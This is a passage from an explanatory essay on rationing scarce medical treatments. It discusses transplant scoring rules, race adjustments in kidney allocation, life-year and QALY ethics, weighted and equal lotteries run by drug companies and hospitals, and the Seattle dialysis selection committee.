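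The scheme worked by its own standard. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that fewer patients died waiting and that survival after transplant did not get worse. But younger patients noticed that they were rarely at the top of the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace such effects to technical decisions that look minor.

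Researchers then applied the score to the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. The table gives the median for each age group.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

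The score counts only the first five years, or 1,826 days, as the British Liver Trust explains. Most recipients of any age live through nearly all of that period, so the young and the old get almost the same credit for survival with a transplant. Their scores differ because the model predicts that younger patients will survive longer on the waiting list, which makes their calculated benefit smaller. The score leaves out the years after the fifth, when a young patient gains most.

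Suppose the younger patient would actually live 30 years with a new liver and the older one 15. After subtracting the table's figures for survival without a transplant, the gain is about 27.6 years for the younger patient and 14.3 for the older one. The score ranks the older patient higher, by almost the same ratio.

The predictions may also be wrong, since the researchers warned of short follow-up and biased waiting-list data. But accurate predictions would not have fixed the five-year limit. Monitoring only deaths on the waiting list would not have revealed this fault either, because those deaths fell.

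NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the model's estimates in October 2022 and removed the effect of one faulty factor, whether the patient was in hospital, in May 2023. Neither change altered the limit. A review committee then proposed a more thorough redesign. Its September 2025 draft recommended a score based on need, no use of age as an unadjusted variable, and a right of appeal, according to *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often starts in early adulthood. At the end of that year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on the new scheme would begin.

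The committee could have kept the benefit rule and counted more years of survival. That would have reversed the disadvantage, putting many older patients at the bottom of the list based on predictions decades ahead. Even one-year survival after a lung transplant is hard to predict, so going back to ranking patients by need is safer.

### Race in kidney estimates, and patients passed over

The American transplant network still gives much of the weight to waiting time when it allocates kidneys. According to Stanford HAI, a 2008 proposal would have maximised the years of life gained by favouring younger recipients for all kidneys. The system that began in 2014 favours the recipients predicted to live longest only when allocating the best fifth of kidneys.

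Waiting time depends on a rule for when waiting begins, and that rule may not be neutral. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 therefore got 20.9 and could not yet start building up waiting time.

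In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that does not include race. The transplant network barred the old race adjustment in 2022, and the next year it told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of it. By early 2024 more than 14,000 patients had received credit for lost time.

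A separate index that rated donated kidneys also used race. It treated a kidney from a Black donor as about 20% more likely to fail, and hospitals discarded a considerable number of usable kidneys as a result. Dale and colleagues cite an analysis of 66,987 transplants in which dropping race barely weakened the index's predictions, lowering its c-statistic from 0.640 to 0.639.

Even a good score helps only if people follow it. The local organisations that recover organs may depart from the list when an organ would otherwise go to waste, such as when several hospitals have refused it and time is short. In February 2025 the New York Times reported that these organisations had skipped patients in nearly a fifth of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the share of a few years earlier. Some had offered organs directly to favoured hospitals. Federal officials have since told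 the network to curb the practice. A strict ban would waste some organs, but it is difficult to tell whether skipping patients was necessary to save an organ or just convenient.

### Lives or life-years?

In the invented example, giving all 100 courses to group A, the sickest, saves 30 lives, while giving them to group B saves 50. People may still prefer to treat the sickest first. Das points out that passing over the sickest can leave everyone feeling that they too might be abandoned, and that many societies treat this as a harm in itself.

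Saving the most lives is easy to defend because it values each person equally, regardless of how long or how well they will live. The argument for counting life-years is that a medicine can only postpone death, so how long it does so ought to matter. Most people would find it odd to treat an extra month and an extra forty years as the same benefit.

These two aims part company because years gained depend on two things:

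expected years gained = fall in the risk of death × years gained per life saved

The medicine cuts the risk of death much less in group C than in group B, but each survivor in C gains 70 years instead of 20, so treating C adds slightly more years of life. Counting only lives saved ignores how many years each survivor gains. Giving 100 courses to C instead of B adds 50 years of life but results in 35 more deaths.

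That result is fragile. If C's survivors gained 66 years instead of 70, B would do better on both counts. The result also depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. NICE normally discounts future health by 3.5% a year. At that rate, B's courses yield about 710 years and C's about 390. An official who said that group C "maximises life-years" would be relying heavily on a choice of discount rate, which few patients have heard of.

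### Age and the complete lives system

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, examined eight principles and concluded that none is enough alone. They thought treating the sickest first was flawed as well as incomplete, because when a shortage is permanent, how ill someone is today is morally arbitrary. A patient whose liver is slowly failing will later be just as ill as today's sickest patient, perhaps at a younger age, but the liver that could have saved them will have gone to someone else.

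Kerstein and Bognar objected that doctors cannot ignore whoever has the greatest medical need. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel replied in *Standing By Our Principles* (2010) that, under absolute scarcity, the people with the greatest need are those who have not yet had a complete life and could benefit substantially. This reply answers the objection mostly by redefining "need", and it does not ease the fear of abandonment.

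A youngest-first rule treats the people who have lived the least, rather than the sickest, as the worst off. Someone who dies at 20 has had much less life than someone who dies at 70, so on this view it is fairer to treat the 20-year-old, even if both would gain the same number of years. Applied strictly, though, the rule would put newborns ahead of everyone else.

The "complete lives" system of Persad and colleagues gives weight to youth, expected years of life gained and the number of lives saved, and uses a lottery to choose between roughly equal candidates. In a public health emergency, it also gives priority to people whose work saves others. The chance of treatment is highest between about 15 and 40 and lower for young children and old people. Adolescents come before infants because adolescents have formed plans and received years of care and schooling that an early death would waste.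 The system considers the upbringing everyone is entitled to at that age, so a poor teenager ranks no lower than a rich one.

Critics call giving priority to younger patients age discrimination. Persad and colleagues answer that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through each age. A person of 65 who loses out to someone of 25 was once 25 too. This argument works well for a rule that has been in force for a lifetime, but less well for a medicine invented last year, because today's 65-year-olds never had first claim on it. They have still had 40 more years of life than the 25-year-olds, and that part of the argument does not depend on how old the rule is.

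Kerstein and Bognar also argued that the system treats children unfairly and gives too little guidance. Persad and colleagues defended the system by applying it to cases. They would save an infant who would live to 80 over a 20-year-old who would gain five years, because only the infant has a chance of a complete life. They lean towards saving one 20-year-old who would gain four years over two 55-year-olds who would gain two each, but would accept a lottery.

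The invented example is harder for Persad and colleagues' system. If the years gained roughly reflect age, group C are children and group B are people about 60. Giving priority to the young and saving the most life-years both favour C, but saving the most lives favours B. Persad and colleagues describe their system as a framework, not an algorithm, so it has no weights for resolving the conflict.

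Kerstein and Bognar offer an algorithm that calculates the ratio by which one option beats the other on each principle, then selects the option with the larger ratio. C leads on life-years by 1,050 to 1,000 (a ratio of 1.05), while B leads on lives by 50 to 15 (a ratio of 3.3), so B gets the courses. That seems right here, but Persad and colleagues found a case in which the method goes wrong. Suppose doctors can either save two people for 30 years each or give 80 people one more week each. Saving the two leads on life-years by about 37.5 to 1, and treating the 80 leads on lives by 40 to 1. Under the algorithm, doctors would therefore treat the 80, adding a total of 80 weeks of life instead of 60 years.

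### The disability objection to QALYs

Counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead of years of life can also put disabled patients at a disadvantage. Persad and colleagues cite an NHS scale that rates life with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of full health. Suppose two patients would each live ten more years if treated, and one of them has impaired mobility that the medicine will not change. Treating that patient yields 8.5 QALYs, compared with 10 for the other. Officials who considered only QALYs would always put the disabled patient second, because of a condition unrelated to the illness being treated.

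The objection is partly about measurement. Someone used to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does, so 0.85 could be the wrong number. The objection is also about equality. Persad and colleagues argue that equal treatment is owed to people, not to QALYs. Even if 0.85 were right, the person would not necessarily have a weaker claim to be rescued.

In a commentary printed with the 2010 reply, McMillan and Hope defend QALYs by arguing that health services mostly choose between treatments, many of which relieve suffering without extending life. A payer that refused to measure quality of life could not compare two such drugs. They accept that QALYs give their starkest results when used as the only factor in a life-or-death choice.

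The two points are compatible, because a payer can use QALYs to decide which medicines to buy without letting a hospital use them to decide which patient lives. American regulators made a similar distinction in a 2024 rule that stops federally funded health programmes from denying or limiting care based on measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life.

Persad and colleagues prefer to count plain life-years, which requires no judgement about how good anyone's life is. Kerstein and Bognar asked about a patient who would spend all the added time unaware of their surroundings. Persad and colleagues replied that a rule could count only years of adequate consciousness. Counting plain years still disadvantages people whose disability shortens their life. Counting lives, or survival over a fairly short period, avoids most of that disadvantage, but the British liver score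 went wrong because it used a short period.

### What carries over to a new medicine

Organs are scarce every year, but manufacturers can usually make more of a new medicine eventually. Persad and colleagues acknowledge that treating the sickest first makes more sense when a shortage is temporary, because those who wait may get another chance, though they add that nobody can guarantee one.

Suppose one course of a medicine is available now and another is due in six months. The more urgent patient has an 80% risk of dying before then and, if treated, a 70% chance of being saved. The less urgent patient has a 10% risk of dying before then and, if treated, a 90% chance of being saved. Treating the more urgent patient first saves an average of 0.70 lives with the first course and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 with the second, for a total of 1.51. Treating the less urgent patient first saves 0.90 and then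 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, for a total of 1.04. If the second course never comes, the totals are 0.70 and 0.90, and the less urgent patient should have gone first.

The best order therefore depends on the delivery date and on how much waiting harms the less urgent patient. In this example, urgency remains the better rule unless a six-month delay cuts that patient's chance of being saved from 90% to below 38%. Scarred lungs do not heal, so the harm from waiting for a drug like rentosertib could be large, but nobody has measured it yet.

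The argument for treating the sickest first also rests on the assumption that too little of the drug exists. American states put the sickest first when they paid for sofosbuvir only in patients with advanced liver disease, but the drug's price had created that shortage.

A second difference from organs is that less is known about how much each patient would benefit. Transplant scores draw on registries with thousands of patients, and even so, *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives uncertain predictions as one reason most countries have relied on urgency. For a new medicine, the only data come from its trials. If 20% of patients died on placebo and 10% on the drug in a subgroup of 80, split evenly between the two, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 percentage points of harm to 25 points of benefit. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial would contain only four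 subgroups of that size, and chance could easily make a subgroup that benefits less appear to benefit more.

Doctors know much more about urgency than about benefit, because they watched the disease for years before the medicine existed. This favours a simple rule for the first months. Doctors would exclude patients whom the medicine almost certainly cannot help and, if more supply is on the way, rank the rest by risk of death. They would not try to rank patients finely by benefit. If no more supply is coming soon, ranking by urgency loses its main advantage, and giving patients equal chances may be fairer than ranking them by unreliable estimates of benefit.

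As trial results come in, expected benefit can count for more. Whoever writes the score should then check what happens to patients after the period it measures. After a one-year trial, they may be tempted to score only one year of benefit, which would repeat the British mistake over a shorter period. Given what happened with heart transplants, the score should also rely more on patients' test results than on treatments that doctors can choose.

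Revision also has to be quick. PSC Support complained in 2025 that changes to the British liver scheme had been agreed but not made for more than five years, and a shortage of a new pill might be over in that time.

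## Should a lottery decide?

When doctors cannot tell which patients would gain most from a new medicine, they can draw lots among those it might help. An equal lottery gives every patient the same chance, while a weighted lottery gives some patients a higher chance for stated reasons. Drug companies and hospitals have used both.

### Why leave it to chance?

The ethicist James Childress made an early case for lotteries in his 1970 essay *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?*, written when dialysis was scarce. He proposed that doctors exclude patients whom treatment could not help, then choose among the rest by lot or in order of arrival. Childress thought that ranking patients by their value to society reduces them to the roles they play, while a draw respects them equally as people. A draw also protects their trust in doctors, since patients who lose do so by chance and not because anyone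 judged their lives to be worth less.

This is an argument against judging social worth, not against saving as many people as possible. The philosopher John Taurek went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Suppose one dying person needs all of a drug and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, so that all six have a 50% chance. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, since each of the five would lose one life, just as the sixth person would. Taken strictly, his argument implies that a government should also toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million, which few people can accept.

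John Broome, another philosopher, defends lotteries without denying that the number of people saved matters. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) explains his theory. In Broome's view, a patient has a claim to a medicine when fairness is a reason to give it to them, and they keep that claim even if someone else has a stronger one. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney and a doctor simply chooses between them, the other patient's claim counts for nothing. A lottery gives even the loser a real chance of getting the kidney, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim.

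Broome then considers claims that are almost equal. It would be strange if fairness required equal chances for people with equal claims, but allowed no chance for someone whose claim was slightly weaker. He therefore proposes a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim.

### What a draw costs in lives

The strongest objection to lotteries is that people die who would have lived under another rule. In the invented example, an equal lottery saves about 31 lives, compared with 50 if group B gets every course.

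If the patients had to pick a rule before anyone knew which group they would be in, they might choose to favour group B. Each would have a 45% chance of surviving without the medicine, 53% under an equal lottery and 57.5% if group B got all of it. But real patients already know how ill they are, and giving everything to group B leaves 300 of them with no chance of treatment.

A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives patients who would benefit more a better chance of treatment. The medicine raises survival by 30 percentage points in group A, 50 in B, 15 in C and 30 in D. Setting each patient's chance of treatment equal to that gain (30% in group A, for example) would take 125 courses, so with only 100 courses, each chance has to be a fifth lower.

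| Rule | Courses to A | B | C | D | Lives saved | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 31 | 663 |
| Chances proportional to gain in survival | 24 | 40 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 670 |
| 50 courses for B, then a proportional draw | 15 | 62.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 41 | 794 |
| Everything to B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |

The figures for the draws are averages. The proportional lottery saves only about a quarter of the 19 lives that the equal lottery loses. The third rule saves more of them and still gives everyone some chance. It adapts a proposal from Jain and colleagues to give part of the supply to the patients with the strongest claims and draw lots for the rest, though their draw would include only patients near the cut-off.

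They limit it because of the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that a person with a very weak claim sometimes wins a weighted lottery. Suppose two patients need the same kidney to survive. With it, one has a 99% chance of survival and the other 1%. A lottery weighted by those chances gives the kidney to the second patient once in every hundred draws, and the first patient then dies so that the second can have a 1% chance of survival.

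On average, though, that draw loses only about one more life per hundred draws than always choosing the stronger patient, exactly the same loss as in a weighted draw between patients with chances of 51% and 49%. A weighted draw loses far more lives when the gap is moderate. With chances of 75% and 25%, it loses one life in every eight draws. A hospital that wants to limit this loss should therefore draw lots only among patients who would benefit about equally.

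### Should uncertain predictions be randomised?

Hospitals increasingly use software to predict who will benefit from treatment. If the software ranks patients and the hospital treats everyone above a cut-off, a patient with a score of 0.51 may live and one with 0.49 may die. Jain and colleagues argue that such a ranking implies more certainty than anyone has. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular patients, and leaving one person out of the training data can sometimes greatly change another's score. A patient's life may then depend on which model the hospital bought.

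One proposal is to train several models on different samples of the same data and give the treatment to anyone whom all the models select. A lottery would allocate the rest of the supply, with each patient's chance depending on how many models selected them.

Jain and colleagues tested partial lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the task was to pick the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for a year. With one common type of model, 64.3% of those chosen by simple ranking stayed unemployed, compared with 64.1% when a lottery decided almost a third of the places. With a less stable type of model, the lottery decided nearly three-quarters of the places, and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

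These losses are small, but with 10,000 courses of a medicine, a drop of 0.2 percentage points would mean 20 fewer going to people who benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that the loss may sometimes be an illusion because the predictions are so uncertain, but this is true only where the ranking contains no information. If a model's estimates are right on average, a patient with a slightly higher score still gains slightly more on average. Uncertainty reduces the benefit lost by using a lottery, but the reason for holding one still has to be fairness.

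They also argue that lotteries make it less likely that the same people lose repeatedly. If three hospitals use the same software, a patient just below the cut-off at one is below it at all three. If each hospital instead held its own draw with a 25% chance of winning, the patient would have a 58% chance of being treated somewhere. In their simulations, lotteries reduced the expected benefit by about 2% but cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. This matters most if AI produces many medicines and the same patients keep missing out, and less for one medicine that a single national programme hands out.

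*Fair by chance?* (2026) makes a more radical proposal for costly treatments such as immunotherapy, which work in relatively few patients. Under this proposal, a patient with a 30% probability of responding well would get a 30% chance of treatment, rather than being refused for falling below the hospital's threshold. The paper accepts that the treatment may then not go to the patients who would respond best.

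Suppose 50 patients each have a 60% probability of responding and another 50 each have a 20% probability. Under this rule, doctors treat on average 30 patients from the first group and 10 from the second, and 20 of the 40 respond. If all 40 courses had gone to the first group, 24 would have responded. The rule also determines how many courses doctors use, so in a physical shortage they would have to scale down everyone's chances of treatment. And the score must predict how much the medicine would help the patient, not just how well the patient will do, or group C would get the highest chances.

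### Three draws run by drug companies

In 1993 the FDA approved Betaseron, a form of interferon beta and the first drug shown to reduce relapses in multiple sclerosis. The disease is usually disabling rather than quickly fatal, but about 100,000 Americans were eligible for the drug and the companies supplying it expected to have enough for only 12,000 to 20,000. Spreading the supply across more patients would not have helped, because the drug works much less well when patients interrupt treatment.

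Berlex Laboratories, which sold the new MS drug, asked neurologists to register eligible patients. A computer then shuffled the names without regard to age, income or where people lived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lottery Set Up for Dispensing New MS Drug*. About 67,000 patients entered, according to Lewin's *Experimental Drug is Prize In a Highly Unusual Lottery* (1994).

Ethicists praised the plan, but many patients were angry. The Roanoke Times' *MS Patients Angered by Plan for Drug Lottery* (1993) reports that they had heard a great deal about the drug's promise and nothing about a shortage. An official of the National Multiple Sclerosis Society wished the manufacturer had started stockpiling before the trials ended, but doubted it was reasonable to expect a company to spend the money before knowing the drug worked.

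Winning a place left open who would pay for the drug. A year's supply cost about $10,000, according to The Independent, though Berlex charged poorer patients less or nothing. At full price, 20,000 patients would have brought in about $50 million in three months. Sales from the October launch to the end of 1993 were only $4 million, and the company blamed insurance problems, according to BioCentury's *Conflicting interests intersect on Betaseron* (1994). Some winners presumably started later or paid less, but even when a lottery ignores income, insurers can still decide who gets treated.

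Two years later the Swiss company Roche held a lottery for saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors, before the FDA had approved it. Companies feared they would not have enough for everyone who asked, so Alberto Avendano, a patients' advocate from the National Association of People With AIDS, proposed a lottery. Roche and the FDA agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New AIDS Drug to Be Offered Via Lottery* (1995). Roche offered free treatment to 2,280 people with advanced AIDS. Demand was so high that it announced a second draw for 2,000 more, the Los Angeles Times' *Hoffman-LaRoche Expands Lottery for AIDS Drug* (1995) reported.

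*Aids victims in drugs lottery* (Hunt, 1995) reported that British campaigners called the draw "inhuman" and wanted strict medical criteria instead. In *Call To Arms* (Sharp, 1997), the American activist Matt Sharp criticized the shortage itself, pointing out that companies had supplied earlier HIV drugs to between 12,000 and 32,000 patients before approval. Makers of protease inhibitors said their drugs were hard to produce, but Sharp wrote that once the FDA let companies charge for a drug, pharmacies across the country sometimes had plenty within 72 hours.

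Sharp needed such drugs himself and was campaigning for them, and a company may well build up stock for a launch. But the FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995, about four months after Roche planned to ship the first free supplies. If Roche could have made more for the summer, the shortage was unnecessary, even though the draw was fair. An independent auditor picked the winners, but checking that a draw is random does not show whether Roche could have supplied everyone.

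The third draw was for Zolgensma, a one-time gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Its American list price was about $2.1 million. In December 2019 its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, offered up to 100 free doses for 2020 (AveXis, 2019). Children had to be under two and live in a country that had not approved the treatment. Their doctors applied for them, and every two weeks a third party made what Novartis called "a blinded selection", according to Medical Xpress (2019).

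The company had consulted a bioethics committee, and in mid-2020 it still had only one licensed production site. But SMA Europe, a federation of patient groups, called a health lottery "an inappropriate way" to meet the need, Muscular Dystrophy UK reports. Citeline's *Novartis ‘Urgently’ Working To Improve Zolgensma Access Program* reports that doctors and patients in Latin America and Asia were much more receptive. AveXis warned that bad publicity might lead other companies to offer no free doses.

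A better objection than dislike of gambling was that the draw gave a baby with no other treatment the same chance as one already taking another drug. The rules admitted children regardless of the type of disease, when symptoms began or what treatment they had already had (Novartis, 2020). Lost nerve cells do not grow back, so waiting even a few weeks could do far more harm to one child than to another. A weighted draw could have taken account of these differences.

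By January 2023, Novartis had given Zolgensma free to nearly 300 children in 36 countries, including those in an earlier American programme, according to its *Zolgensma Global Managed Access Program in 2023* (2023). It then cut the global programme back to a dozen countries, according to pharmaphorum's *Free access to Zolgensma curbed, says Novartis*.

### Pittsburgh's weighted lottery

In spring 2020 American hospitals ran short of remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. Several states gave it to hospitals on request or on a first-come, first-served basis, according to *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation*. Pennsylvania advised its hospitals against both first-come, first-served and equal lotteries. Neither favours patients who would benefit more or communities that the disease has hit hardest, as the Pennsylvania Department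 of Health's *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19* explains. (Massachusetts combined reserved shares with a draw.)

In western Pennsylvania, the first supply went to a single large hospital in Pittsburgh. UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh's hospital group, shared it among all 21 of its hospitals in the region and held one weighted lottery for them every day. White, McCreary and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, report the weights and the average chances that resulted:

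| Patients | Weight | Chance in an equal lottery | Chance in the weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood | +25% | 48% | 57% |
| Frontline essential workers | +25% | 47% | 60% |
| Likely to die of another illness within a year | −50% | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or heart-lung machine | −50% | 70% | 57% |

UPMC added each patient's weights together, so if the basic chance was 50%, a nurse's aide from a disadvantaged neighbourhood had a chance of 50% × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 75%. A computer picked a number from 1 to 100, and the aide got the drug if the number was 75 or lower. The basic chance changed as supplies came in, so it was not the same for every group in the table. UPMC introduced the weight for ventilated patients only after evidence emerged that remdesivir helped them less.

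The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) gives reasons for the other weights. Essential workers, who included bus drivers and shop staff as well as nurses, took risks to keep others alive. Death rates in the poorest areas were more than twice those in areas with little poverty. Patients close to death from another illness had less to gain. These reasons support the direction of each weight but not its size. Nobody measured how much stronger an essential worker's claim was, and a committee could have defended 10% or 50% as easily as the policy's 25%.

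Over 24 days the hospitals had 55 courses for 93 eligible patients, and they used every course. Black and white patients got the drug at similar rates, 61% and 59%. White and colleagues call this an improvement on the racial gaps that other studies had found, but not necessarily enough to reduce the gap in deaths. With only 93 patients, the differences in who got the drug were too small to distinguish from chance.

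The hospitals also had to guess how many patients would arrive. If they set the chances too low, medicine would sit unused while patients went without. If they set them too high, the medicine would run out and later arrivals would have no chance. UPMC deliberately set the chances a little high, and the supply ran out for the last three days of the shortage.

In the winter of 2021–22, UPMC held another weighted lottery, for an antibody that protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. UPMC had 450 doses for 10,834 people in the most vulnerable group, and gave anyone from a disadvantaged neighbourhood two entries. People from these neighbourhoods won 29% of the doses, compared with the 17% expected in an equal lottery.

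But only 125 of the 450 winners received the antibody, according to *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023). Another 181 declined it, 86 did not answer repeated calls, and most of the rest turned out to be ineligible. The extra entries did little for Black patients because only 3 of the 41 Black winners received the antibody, compared with 118 of 402 white winners. Uptake was low even though UPMC had entered everyone automatically, offered free transport to some and opened 22 treatment centres.

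### How a draw shows whether a medicine works

A lottery can also provide evidence about whether a medicine works that a queue or an auction cannot. Patients who get a medicine by paying for it are usually richer than those who don't, and may live longer for that reason alone. In a large draw, winners and losers are alike on average except for the medicine. If the winners live longer, the medicine is probably the cause.

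Britain's Medical Research Council took advantage of this in 1947. It had a small amount of streptomycin, a new American antibiotic, and reserved much of it for forms of tuberculosis that were otherwise almost always fatal. Too little was left to treat everyone with tuberculosis of the lungs, so the council reasoned that a randomised trial was acceptable, since most of these patients would have gone without the drug anyway. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 treated with bed rest alone. The bacteria often became resistant, however, and much of the benefit did not last. The trial still became a model for later ones, although the council did not tell the patients on bed rest that they were in a trial, which ethics committees would not allow today.

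Roche missed a similar opportunity with saquinavir. Harrington (1995), writing for the Treatment Action Group, an AIDS activist organisation, complained that Roche had randomised thousands of patients without planning to compare the lottery's winners with its losers. Collecting the data would not have denied anyone treatment, though the comparison would have been short because the drug was soon approved and the losers could get it too.

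The results of a weighted lottery need more careful analysis. Suppose a medicine halves the risk of death. Without it, 20% of patients from poor areas die, as do 10% of other patients. Each group has 100 patients, and the draw gives those from poor areas a 75% chance of treatment and the others 25%. Overall, 8.75% of treated patients die, compared with 12.5% of untreated patients, so the medicine seems to cut deaths by only 30%. Comparing winners and losers within each group gives the correct figure of 50%. Researchers can do this only if the hospital records each patient's chance of winning.

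The draw also has to be large. To detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 10% reliably, researchers need about 200 winners and 200 losers. Pittsburgh's remdesivir draw had 55 winners and 38 losers. Douglas White, who led it, recommends one central lottery for many hospitals and a single registry of results, in *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*. The registry must follow the losers as closely as the winners. Because there is no placebo, patients know whether they won. This can distort results that depend on how they feel, but it affects a count of deaths much less.

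For an AI-discovered medicine, such a draw could fill gaps left by the trials that led to approval. If 4,000 patients entered a draw for 2,000 courses of a drug like rentosertib, a subgroup making up a tenth of them would have 400 patients, about half of them winners. That is five times as many patients as a subgroup of 80 in a Phase 3 trial. Doctors could use the results to set the weights for the next draw, or stop drawing lots among patients who turned out to benefit very differently. They should end the draws once there is enough for everyone, even if more data would be useful, because only the shortage made it acceptable to leave patients untreated.

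## Who should choose, and by what procedure?

Even a lottery needs people to decide who may enter and how much each reason for priority counts. In the early 1960s, doctors in Seattle let seven local citizens choose which patients would get dialysis, and the dispute over how the citizens chose helped found modern medical ethics.

### Seven citizens and three machines

A dialysis machine, or artificial kidney, passes a patient's blood along a membrane that removes waste and excess fluid. Early machines could not keep anyone alive for long, because each connection destroyed an artery and a vein. In 1960, Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this problem with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm (Sanford, *What Scribner Wrought*, 2010). His first patient, a 39-year-old machinist named Clyde Shields, was dying when he got the tube and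 lived another 11 years.

The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for 9 to 12 patients. According to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*, 60 people needed those places. Each patient would need treatment for life, at $15,000 a year.

Doctors first ruled out anyone who had another serious illness or seemed unable to endure the treatment. A committee appointed by the county medical society then chose among the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They were unpaid and anonymous, and they asked not to know the patients' names.

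Alexander (1962), a journalist at *Life* magazine, described how they worked. On the doctors' advice, they turned away everyone over 45, because older patients often developed complications, and all children, partly because giving a child a place might mean denying one to a parent. They also limited the programme to residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research. To choose among the remaining candidates, they agreed to weigh age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance, future potential and references.

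Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. They had two places for five candidates, and the centre's medical director told them that none of the five could survive until another place came free, so they could not choose by urgency. The housewife on the committee pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The state official worried about penalising people who had provided for their families. The surgeon took one man's church work as a sign of character that would help him through treatment, and the lawyer replied that it would also help him through a lingering death. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six.

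After an hour and a half, the committee chose an aircraft worker with six children and a churchgoing businessman with three. They passed over a chemist, an accountant and a woman from Walla Walla whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. Alexander concluded that a candidate would do well to father many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

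Ability to pay also limited who could apply. According to Sanford, by 1965 the centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The town of Shelton raised the $30,000 for a young milkman with pancake breakfasts and bake sales. A war veteran withdrew his application because he did not want his neighbours' charity.

### May a committee judge a patient's worth to society?

In a 1968 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier called this way of choosing an "ethical muddle, and worse". They thought the committee had measured people by the values of the middle-class suburbs, and that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that doctors might need wide discretion while dialysis was still an experiment, but argued that once it was established, justice required an open and fair procedure. They did not know which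 rule was best, but they preferred any of the alternatives they considered to comparing people's social worth case by case.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher disagreed the following year, in *The Allocation of Exotic Medical Lifesaving Therapy*. He proposed comparing patients by their chance of successful treatment, life expectancy, role in a family, likely future contributions and past services. He argued that society invests a scarce resource in the person it saves, so it may consider the likely return. Rescher acknowledged that no one could measure these things exactly. He wanted to use the comparison only to narrow the field, then hold a lottery among the remaining candidates, who would be roughly equal.

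Rescher was right that a death harms people other than the patient. The prospects of six children depended on whether the aircraft worker got a place, and a rule that ignores them leaves out something that matters. But a committee cannot count such harms without deciding how much they matter compared with everything else a person does. The Seattle lawyer believed that candidates should be chosen for their contribution to society, but he was not sure he would put a great composer ahead of a mother of six.

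Predictions of patients' future contributions are poor, and the easiest evidence to collect is education and earnings. A committee that relies on this evidence will tend to favour the same people as an auction would. Sick people also have to persuade strangers that they are useful, which is much of what James Childress objected to when he defended lotteries.

In 2009, ethics advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considered how to ration ventilators in a severe influenza pandemic. Sanford reports that they cited the outcry over Seattle and rejected any judgement of a person's overall worth. They were less sure about the narrower idea of giving priority to people whose work saves others during the emergency. They called it "highly controversial" and wanted good evidence that it was necessary and would work.

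The narrower claim can be tested. Suppose a medicine raises a nurse's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and another patient's by 50. Treating nurses first saves more lives only if each nurse who survives because of it goes on to save, on average, more than two-thirds of a life that would otherwise be lost. A nurse who needs months to recover will probably not do that before the shortage ends. Nobody could do a similar calculation for a chemist's education or a businessman's church work.

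### How Medicare ended the selection

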